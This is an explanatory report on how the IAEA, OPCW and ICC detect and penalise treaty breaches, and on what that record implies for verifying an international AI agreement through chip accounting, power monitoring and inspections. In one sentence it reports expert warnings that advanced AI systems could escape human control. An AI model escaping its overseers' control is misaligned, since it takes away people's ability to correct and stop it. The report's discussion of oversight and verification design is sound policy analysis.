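# Enforcing international treaties: the record of the ICC, OPCW and IAEA, and what it implies for governing AI

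## What treaty enforcement is and how the three bodies are built

Treaty enforcement is everything that states and international bodies do to penalize or reverse a suspected breach of an agreement. It differs from law enforcement inside a country because no government has authority over the states that sign treaties. People who ask how states could enforce an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) usually point to three existing bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the worldwide ban on chemical arms. The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

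### Why consent comes first

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A government usually consents by first signing the treaty, which signals intent, and later ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. The country becomes a state party, and owes the other parties full compliance, only after it ratifies.

When Syrians began to report chemical weapons attacks in 2012 and 2013, the OPCW could not take up the allegations because Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the teaching unit *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*. States can also withdraw their consent after joining. An IAEA member, for example, may leave the agency by giving written notice.

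Companies and private persons are not parties to treaties, so the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons oblige each state party to write the prohibitions into its own law and apply them to everyone on its territory. A firm that makes a banned nerve agent breaks its own country's criminal law, and the OPCW takes the matter up with that country. The same teaching unit describes these national measures as uneven, both between treaties and among the states party to each. This matters for the design of an AI agreement because private companies build most of the systems it would cover.

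### Four jobs under one word

"Enforcement" often stands for four jobs that different people do, with different powers.

Verification is checking whether a state does what a treaty requires, using reports, instruments or inspectors. It can uncover facts such as a broken seal, a missing drum, or traces of uranium where the state had declared none. A ruling is a legal conclusion based on such facts. It is usually a non-compliance finding, a formal decision by a treaty body that a state has broken its obligations. For example, the IAEA Board restated in a resolution that Iran's failures to cooperate "constitute non-compliance" with its inspection agreement (IAEA, 2026). A penalty makes the violator worse off, through anything from the loss of a vote to a trade embargo or a prison term. In a reversal, the state restores what the treaty was supposed to secure by giving up the material, destroying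 the stockpile or opening the site.

People mix up penalty and reversal more than any other pair. A state under sanctions may grow poorer and still keep its weapons. Reversal may need far more than a penalty. Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes after it lost a war in 1991. The United Nations (UN) Security Council made disarmament a term of the ceasefire and sent inspectors to supervise the destruction.

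Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out who does what when a breach is suspected. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether a breach has occurred. If it finds one, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state doesn't remedy the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. When the Board reports a case to the Security Council, it is making a referral, which hands the case to a more powerful body to consider punishment but imposes none itself.

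Technical staff do the first of these jobs and governments do most of the rest. Even when inspectors are certain of what they found, there may be no ruling, because the decision is made by national delegates who vote as their governments instruct. *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* describes findings of non-compliance as "ultimately political processes", though they can rest on scientific work. At the ICC, judges make the rulings rather than national delegates.

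### The IAEA

The IAEA's founding Statute opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect the following year. The agency has about 180 members. With some 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, it is by far the largest of the three bodies. Its two tasks are to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to operate safeguards, its system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections for nuclear material.

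All IAEA members meet once a year in the General Conference. Between those meetings, the 35-state Board of Governors makes the decisions that matter for enforcement. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced member of any world region that the ten leave out. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The leading nuclear states therefore sit on the Board more or less permanently, but every member has one vote and none can block a decision alone. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, including findings of non-compliance, while the budget needs two thirds.

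The IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to any person whose work involves safeguarded material, but only where a state has asked for safeguards or accepted them in an agreement. The terms of that agreement determine what inspectors may see. A separate treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), obliges most countries to conclude such an agreement. Under the NPT, every party except five recognised nuclear powers renounces nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards.

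The IAEA can take some steps against a state without anyone's permission. Its Board can declare a state in breach over that state's objections, publish the finding and refer the case. It can also withdraw help that the agency itself provides. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference can suspend the membership rights of a state that has "persistently violated" the rules, by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. These penalties made more sense in 1956, when the drafters expected the agency to become a major supplier of nuclear material, which it could then withhold. It never became one, so a state that buys its fuel and reactors elsewhere loses little when the IAEA cuts it off.

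### The OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded in 1992 and in force since 1997, created a dedicated organisation, the OPCW. All 193 states parties, nearly every country in the world, are automatically members. The highest body is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member sits. An Executive Council of 41 elected states handles compliance between the Conference's sessions, and a Technical Secretariat of roughly 500 people carries out inspections and investigations.

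The Conference approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027 (OPCW, 2025), down from €85.1 million in the 2024 budget (OPCW, 2024). These are small sums for a body that monitors a global industry. About 40 per cent of the 2026 money goes to verification. The budget covers 210 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2026, with 241 planned for 2027. Members' late payments reduce the money available further; when the Conference took the decision, 32 states were behind on their contributions, and delegates noted that the organisation was using its reserve fund to cover cash shortfalls.

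States that join the Convention agree in advance to be inspected. They must file declarations of their relevant sites and chemicals, and the Secretariat carries out inspections to check them. Any state party may also demand a challenge inspection of another, which has no right to refuse. These inspections can begin on as little as 12 hours' notice.

After a breach, the Executive Council can bring the case before the Conference or, if it is grave and urgent, directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes out of 41, which is a higher threshold than the IAEA Board's. The Conference can suspend a state's rights and recommend that members restrict trade with it. It did both to Syria, then restored the country's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's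 voting rights*, 2026). The Convention rules out expulsion because a state outside the treaty would no longer have to accept inspections, although Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, states that the OPCW can remove a member.

Great powers have no reserved seats on the OPCW's Executive Council. In November 2026, Russia received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, its fourth consecutive failure to win election, as the Ukrainian agency UNN reported in *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

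### The ICC

The third body, the ICC, is a court that tries individuals. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, dates from 1998 and took effect in 2002. The treaty has 125 states parties (The Hague Insider, *After the ICC Assembly*, 2026), but the United States, China, Russia and India have not joined. The states parties meet in an Assembly that elects the judges and the Prosecutor, sets the budget and oversees management, but has no say in individual cases. Eighteen judges serve single nine-year terms. The Prosecutor runs an independent office that investigates and brings charges, and a Registry handles administration. The court has around 900 staff.

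Lack of money does not hold the ICC back. Its Assembly of States Parties approved €195.5 million for 2025 in the *Resolution of the Assembly of States Parties on the proposed programme budget* (2024), more than twice what the OPCW spends in a year. Members mostly pay on time. According to the Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026), about 94 per cent of the contributions due for 2026 had arrived by the end of April, and the court had no trouble paying its bills.

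The ICC's legal powers go further than those of the other two bodies. The Prosecutor can open an investigation when a state party or the Security Council refers a situation, or without a referral if a panel of judges agrees. The judges can then issue arrest warrants, even for serving heads of government, without any government's approval. Because the court may act on crimes committed on the territory of a state party, it can charge citizens of countries that never joined. This is a large part of why Washington objects to the court and has sanctioned its elected officials. The sanctions led the Assembly to move its 2026 session from New York to The Hague, as the ICC announced in *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

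These powers have two limits. Under the rule of complementarity, the court acts only where national courts are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute. The court also has no police, so it relies on governments to arrest suspects and hand them over. Because the Rome Statute requires the accused to be present at trial, the court cannot try a suspect who remains at large because no state will arrest them.

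### The Security Council and the veto

The IAEA and the OPCW both refer their hardest cases to the UN Security Council, so its rules affect what either can achieve. The Council has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The permanent members are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises.

The Security Council has two powers that the treaty bodies lack. Once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, it can order economic sanctions or authorise military force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Its decisions also bind every UN member, because all members accepted that duty by signing the Charter. The Council can therefore impose obligations on a state that never joined a treaty or has withdrawn from it. The General Assembly, where all UN members sit, can only make recommendations.

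A substantive decision by the UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. Permanent members do not have to abstain from Chapter VII votes on their own conduct, so they can block action against themselves or their allies.

A vote in September 2026 shows how the IAEA Board and the Security Council differ. The Board decided by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report its resolutions on Iran to the Council, and Russia and China were two of the three opponents, diplomats told Al-Monitor (2026). Russia and China lost that vote, but either could veto a sanctions resolution in the Council.

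The Council has still imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme and run the disarmament of Iraq. But it acts only when none of its five permanent members objects strongly enough to veto, and that depends more on the violator's relations with those members than on how serious the breach is.

The table sets out who does what. The Council has a row of its own because so many cases end there.

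| Body | Who detects | Who rules | Who punishes | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Its safeguards inspectors | Board of Governors: 35 states, simple majority | The Board can end nuclear assistance and the General Conference can suspend membership rights; anything heavier needs the Security Council or individual states | The state |
| OPCW | Inspectors and investigators of the Technical Secretariat | Executive Council (41 states) and Conference of the States Parties | The Conference can suspend rights and recommend trade limits; anything heavier needs the Security Council or individual states | The state |
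| ICC | The Prosecutor's investigators | Judges | Judges pass sentence; governments make the arrests and provide the prisons | The individual |
| UN Security Council | Mostly other bodies, sometimes a commission that it sets up | Fifteen states, any of five with a veto | The Council orders sanctions or authorises force; member states carry them out | States, and persons or firms that the Council lists |

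### What an AI agreement would have to govern

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights in a training run, a computation that repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts or performs well on its training material. A frontier training run aims to produce one of the most capable models in the world. It takes weeks or months and a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. A chip cluster is a set of these chips, often tens of thousands, wired together in one or more data centres to work on a single job.

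Treaty designers are drawn to compute because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, while data and algorithms can be copied in seconds. Researchers have compared these chips to the uranium and plutonium that the IAEA tracks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that several of the leading proposals rely on controlling inputs, and that advocates of this approach concede two weaknesses. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden cluster is harder to find than hidden nuclear material. And once somebody has released or stolen a model's weights, others can run the model without repeating the training, a form of spread with no real nuclear counterpart.

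An agreement on AI would aim to prevent roughly two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Wasil describes a government directing an advanced system to develop new biological weapons or cyberweapons, and reports expert warnings that AI systems could become powerful enough to escape human control. On this view, a race between states makes both harms more likely because each side has reason to build before it knows how to build safely. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) likewise lists AI that speeds up work on chemical or biological weapons, and increasingly autonomous systems, among the risks that call for international action.

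An "IAEA for AI" has been a common proposal since 2023, when Sam Altman and two other leaders of the AI company OpenAI called for a similar international authority to oversee the most powerful AI systems. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them into seven types, from scientific panels to joint laboratories. Only one of the seven types is meant to enforce standards or restrictions.

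The critics in Hatz's review point to the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the dominance of private firms and the absence of any shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear arrangements would not work for AI. That seems right, but the slogan has a more basic problem. The IAEA offers a model for verification and rulings, but it relies on referral to the Security Council for penalties, and the two countries at the centre of AI competition, the United States and China, both hold a veto there. A faithful copy of the agency would therefore have inspectors and a board but almost no means of penalising either country for a breach.

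Microsoft's volume suggests asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution to copy. Enforcement has five functions, each of which depends on the one before. First, someone has to detect the breach, at both declared and undeclared sites. Second, a body with the authority to do so has to rule that the treaty was broken and, if the culprit is in doubt, identify who did it. The third function is the penalty, imposed through the Security Council if its members allow it, or through restrictions on trade and supply if they do not. Fourth, the penalty has to reach the people and companies responsible. Finally, the enforcing body has to keep its members, funding and staff while the states it has accused push back.

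## Detecting a breach at declared and undeclared sites

A state can cheat on a treaty such as the NPT by taking material from a declared site and hiding the loss, or by building a site that it never declares. The IAEA and the OPCW have developed thorough routines for detecting cheating at declared sites. Their record of finding undeclared sites is much weaker, and the initial lead has often come from a war, a defector or a foreign intelligence service.

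### Routine checks on declared nuclear material

According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, IAEA safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time, and to deter states through the risk of early detection. Inspectors need one number for what quantity is significant and another for how quickly they must detect its diversion.

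A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The current safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. How quickly inspectors must detect a loss depends on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else. The glossary's 2001 edition gives the corresponding detection goals.

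| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside spent reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

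Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of the most dangerous material within a month, but a state that took plutonium metal could have the weapon parts ready in seven to ten days. This conversion time leaves out transport and assembly, so it is only part of breakout time, which runs from the start of a breach until the violator has what the treaty was meant to prevent. Governments can react only in the breakout time that remains after detection.

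Routine checking begins when a state declares its nuclear facilities and material to the IAEA. The state sends the design of each facility, and for a new plant it does this before any nuclear material arrives. It then reports regularly on how much material it holds and where. Inspectors compare each building with its design, and they keep the right to do so until they have confirmed that the plant is out of service.

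The next step is accounting. For each area of a plant, the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the closing stock. The IAEA calls any gap "material unaccounted for". The gap should be zero in a store of intact fuel assemblies, but the accounts of a plant that handles powders and liquids never balance exactly, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. The agency therefore estimates the standard deviation of the gap, σ, from the instruments' known errors, and typically treats a gap as significant only if it exceeds two or three times σ.

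At a large plant, a lot of plutonium could therefore go missing without raising an alarm. If a plant handles 800 kilograms between stocktakings, with a σ of 1 per cent, or 8 kilograms, its accounts would not normally trigger an alarm until 16 or 24 kilograms had gone, enough for two or three bombs. The IAEA's glossary acknowledges that a thief can rely on measurement error to hide a theft without falsifying the accounts, and that the chance of detection is low where measurements are poor or the plant is very large. A thief who does falsify the accounts runs the risk that an inspector will measure the right container and find it short.

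Seals and cameras help inspectors monitor a site between visits. An inspector seals a container so that nobody can open it without leaving a mark, which avoids having to measure the contents again at every visit. By the IAEA's count, its staff verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras in 2023. They also bought 1,768 commercial satellite images and collected 600 environmental samples, mostly by wiping surfaces to pick up any microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

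Inspection comes last. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites in 2024. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to points in the plant that the state and the agency agreed in advance. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. Sometimes they inspect several plants at once, so that one can't lend material to another for the count. To protect the state, the rules limit routine inspection of a reactor to 50 person-days a year and let the government turn down individual inspectors.

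### How many items an inspector has to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a store, so they take a random sample and calculate how large it has to be.

Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium in each. To steal one significant quantity, the operator has to empty ten cans and refill them with something of the same weight. The inspector wants at most a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten.

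If the inspector picks *n* of the *N* cans at random, each falsified can has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample. The chance that all *r* falsified cans escape is then about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of a miss, and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's rule:

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*r*))

Here *N* is 200, *r* is 10 and β is 0.05. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so *n* is 200 × 0.259, or 51.8, and the inspector measures 52 cans. An exact calculation puts the chance of missing all ten at 4.5 per cent, so the approximation is slightly conservative.

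The agency commonly uses detection probabilities of 90, 50 or 20 per cent, which would require measuring 42, 14 or 5 cans in this store. The sample grows quickly when the thief needs fewer cans. If a single can held all 8 kilograms, the inspector would have to measure 190 of the 200 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the theft.

A thief could instead take 40 grams from every can. Any sample would then contain falsified cans, but the inspector would need an instrument precise enough to detect that each was 5 per cent short. The IAEA therefore splits the chance of detection into the probability of selecting a falsified item and the probability of recognising it once selected. The sampling rule accounts only for the first and assumes the second is 100 per cent. If the inspector had only a one-in-ten chance of recognising a falsified can, the chance of missing all ten empty cans with a sample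 of 52 would rise from about 5 per cent to 77 per cent. Even measuring all 200 cans would leave a 35 per cent chance of missing them.

With nuclear material this is a manageable problem. Plutonium has a weight and emits radiation, and a more precise instrument usually settles the matter.

### Destroying the declared chemical weapons

The OPCW's best result also comes from declared sites. On 7 July 2023 it confirmed that states had irreversibly destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared (OPCW, 2023). By its count, they had destroyed 72,304.34 tonnes since 1997.

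Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile. When it ratified the Convention in 1997, it had ten years to do so. Extensions gave it until the end of September 2023, and it finished more than two months before that deadline. OPCW (2024) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of the last 358 tonnes in the final year.

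No other treaty has removed as much of an entire class of weapons under international supervision. But this was the easier half of the work, because the owners had handed over the inventories, wanted to be rid of old and leaking munitions, and let inspectors watch the destruction. The total also covers only what states chose to declare, and some declarations, such as Syria's, turned out to be incomplete.

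### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had been under IAEA safeguards since the 1970s. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Iraq had spread the programme over several undeclared sites. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the ones the inspectors knew.

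The inspectors did their job, which was to check that Iraq's declaration was correct. The part they could see was correct, but they had neither the right nor the information to check whether the declaration was complete.

In 1993 the IAEA began a review, Programme 93+2, to close this gap. Some remedies, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could already enter, needed no new permission. Others went beyond what states had agreed to, so the agency drafted a second agreement for them to sign. The Board of Governors approved the template for it, the Model Additional Protocol, in 1997.

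A state that accepts the protocol must also report uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places and others the state has not declared. They can get in within 24 hours, and sometimes with as little as two hours' notice. They used this right 149 times in 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*.

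If a state has only the older type of agreement, the IAEA can conclude that the state's declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, the agency needs the protocol and usually years of evaluation. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, notes that the IAEA had drawn this conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still working on 63 others that had accepted the protocol.

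States can decline to sign the Additional Protocol. In mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with a safeguards agreement had the protocol in force (IAEA, 2025). That is a high share for a voluntary obligation, but a government with something to hide has an obvious reason to stay among the other 47.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

Before the protocol, the IAEA already had one tool for undeclared sites, the special inspection. This is an inspection that is additional to the routine ones or gives inspectors access to more places. The agency can request one when the information a state provides is not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency and the state must consult first, and the state must agree to any extra access. If the matter is urgent, the Board can demand that the state act without delay.

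In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. But the mix of isotopes in the IAEA's samples from the plant suggested several operations over several years, and so possibly much more plutonium than North Korea had admitted. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two undeclared buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like stores for the waste. Waste from each operation would have allowed the inspectors to work out how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

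In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both buildings, and the Board backed the request. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no nuclear purpose, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found the country in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, but the inspectors still did not get in.

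Detection worked well in this case. Chemical analysis exposed the false declaration within months, and the refusal of access gave the Board something definite to rule on. But a right of access is of little use against a government that prefers the consequences of refusing, and the episode seems to have left the agency wary of special inspections. The only other one in that period took place in Romania in 1992, at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done.

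### The reactor at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building in the desert near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States published its evidence that the building was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria was a party to the NPT but had declared nothing at the site, and the IAEA had not known about the building before the raid.

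Syria allowed inspectors one visit, in June 2008, after it had cleared away the rubble and put up a new building on the spot. They still found particles of processed uranium in the soil. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria also refused requests to return or to see three other sites that might have been connected to the reactor. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection but did not.

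In May 2011 the Director General reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June, nearly four years after the raid, the Board found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action.

The agency reached a sound conclusion about a demolished site even though Syria obstructed it, and a few specks of uranium were enough to undermine Syria's cover story. The agency's ability to give early warning is harder to defend. If nobody had bombed the reactor, routine checks would not have revealed it before Syria switched it on.

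*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two similar cases. An opposition group in exile exposed Iran's secret nuclear facilities in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, so the Soviet case is little evidence of how well inspection works. Iran, however, was under safeguards, and once the exiles had named the sites, the IAEA sent inspectors and established the breach. The agency's strength has been turning outside suspicions into findings that other governments could trust.

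### The inspection that no state has demanded

The OPCW's challenge inspection, which the accused state can't refuse, is on paper the strongest tool in either treaty. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention. The OPCW has trained for such inspections repeatedly, but no state has requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997.

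Political protection is part of the explanation. According to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), states do not demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a great power as its patron. The patron could not block the inspection, because it has at most one vote on the OPCW's Executive Council. But it could retaliate against the accuser and, if it is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, veto any punishment that followed. An accuser might reasonably see little point in demanding an inspection under those conditions.

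The rules also discourage states from accusing one another. The accuser has to name the site and give grounds, which may come from a spy or an intercepted call that it wants to keep secret. The accused state must allow some access inside the site no later than 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, which is long enough to move drums of chemicals. It may also cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors see. If they find nothing, a guilty state will appear to have been cleared. The accuser also risks a demand to inspect its own military laboratories or chemical plants.

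There are also easier options. A government can question the suspected state in private, or publish its suspicions and impose its own sanctions. After an attack with chemical weapons, the OPCW can investigate the alleged use under a separate procedure.

The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating even though no state has ever requested one. We can't tell from the record, because there could be no requests whether the threat deterred cheating or had no effect. But each year without a request makes a first request look more like a hostile act.

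### Counting chips and knowing what they compute

For an AI agreement, the equivalent of a declared site is a data centre whose owner has reported its chips. Counting chips would in some ways be easier than accounting for plutonium, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, while plutonium can be lost in pipes as dust or liquid.

The sampling arithmetic also looks encouraging. If a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them to train a forbidden model, the rule gives a sample of only 300 chips (*N* = 100,000, *r* = 1,000, β = 0.05).

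The sampling rule works only if inspectors can recognise misuse in the items they check. That is true of a can missing its plutonium, which stays short until somebody refills it, but not of a chip. A chip that worked on a forbidden model yesterday may be running a weather forecast today, and it looks the same as its neighbours. If inspectors could recognise only one in ten of the 1,000 misused chips, the sample of 300 would miss the violation 74 per cent of the time. If they could recognise none, checking all 100,000 chips would not help. A computation also leaves behind nothing like the uranium particles at Dair Alzour, unless some device recorded it while it ran.

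*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts checking AI systems with checking missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that such checks rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat against an objective standard, and that nothing comparable exists for finding out whether an AI system will do harm.

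Some physical signals do help to detect a breach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each one is to use. A large training run draws a lot of power for a long time, and infrared imaging from a distance can pick up the heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling or molecular simulation, and no published study measures how often it would raise a false alarm. Software classifiers that also use network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but only with cooperative users. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on an operator who disguises training as other work, as a violator would.

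Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to contain it. Today's chips already have performance counters, but their makers designed them for finding bugs, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware. Chip-making is also slowly spreading to more producers, which would make it harder to get a meter into every chip.

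Ansari also argues that the hardware need not be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves evidence. IAEA seals work on the same principle, and many are little more than a loop of wire and a metal cap.

### Six ways to check the computing itself

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, offers the most detailed plan for establishing what chips are doing as well as counting them. It divides the job into declared and undeclared computing, much as nuclear inspectors would. For declared computing, a verifier has to confirm that developers trained the models as they reported and that the models pass the tests the rules require. For undeclared computing, it has to confirm that known data centres have no unexplained spare capacity and that nobody is hiding other data centres or large scattered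 collections of chips.

They then describe six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs what it runs for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; the supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
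| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted chips repeat parts of it | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
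| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the results |

The third layer is the closest to nuclear accounting. A developer declares a training run and keeps a record of it, including copies of the model at intermediate stages. The verifier repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run on trusted chips and checks whether the results match. A stretch that the developer had falsified should fail to reproduce, which would restore the condition that the sampling rule needs. The verifier then compares the total declared work with the amount that the data centre could have done, estimated from its power meters. Any shortfall in the declared work corresponds to "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting.

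It has the same weakness, because chips rarely run at full capacity and how close they get depends on the job. If the verifier could estimate the output of a 100,000-chip data centre only to within 10 per cent, the work of 10,000 chips could fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of this kind among the open research problems, along with detecting code or data that a developer has crafted to pass the repeat test while concealing something else.

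They sketched a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect states to be able to circumvent all three hardware layers until research and work on building the equipment have progressed substantially. The three layers that rely on people could begin much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Defectors and exiles have a good record of exposing secret weapons programmes, which is some reason to take whistleblowers seriously. A government that punishes the families of those who talk would weaken that layer considerably.

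The plan also covers only large projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It deliberately excludes smaller ones, partly to spare ordinary users. Even if a verifier proves that a model stayed below a limit, the limit may be set at the wrong level. Baker and colleagues leave the question of where to set it to other research.

Confidentiality may be harder to protect in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. *The Agency's Safeguards System*, a set of general IAEA rules from the 1960s reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), restricts specific findings to the Board and to staff who need them, and lets the agency publish little beyond summary lists unless the states concerned agree. Those limits suffice when the secret is how many kilograms of material are in a vault. But an AI inspector able to copy a model's weights could take the product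 itself, so Baker and colleagues want the analysis done on secured machines that report only whether the rules were kept.

### Inspections that need no accuser

At a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues from Uppsala University analysed how past treaties organised their inspections, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by who does the inspecting: the parties themselves, a new organisation that the treaty creates, or an existing one.

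In two-state treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with many members relied on an international organisation in 47.4 per cent of cases, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-state treaties. Such organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses forbidding interference with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, came from two-state treaties.

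Andersson Sundén and colleagues derive a design for AI from this. A new organisation would monitor continuously, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres routinely and others when something looked wrong. The most original proposal is to replace the challenge inspection with one triggered automatically by an anomaly in the computing data, so that no state would have to accuse another.

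The figures show what negotiators wrote into treaties, not which arrangements caught violators, so they support the proposal only to the extent that common arrangements tend to work. The study identifies three ways in which AI differs from arms control. First, the same chips serve medicine and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector can test for sarin. Second, AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold. Third, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The study also sets aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to such a treaty.

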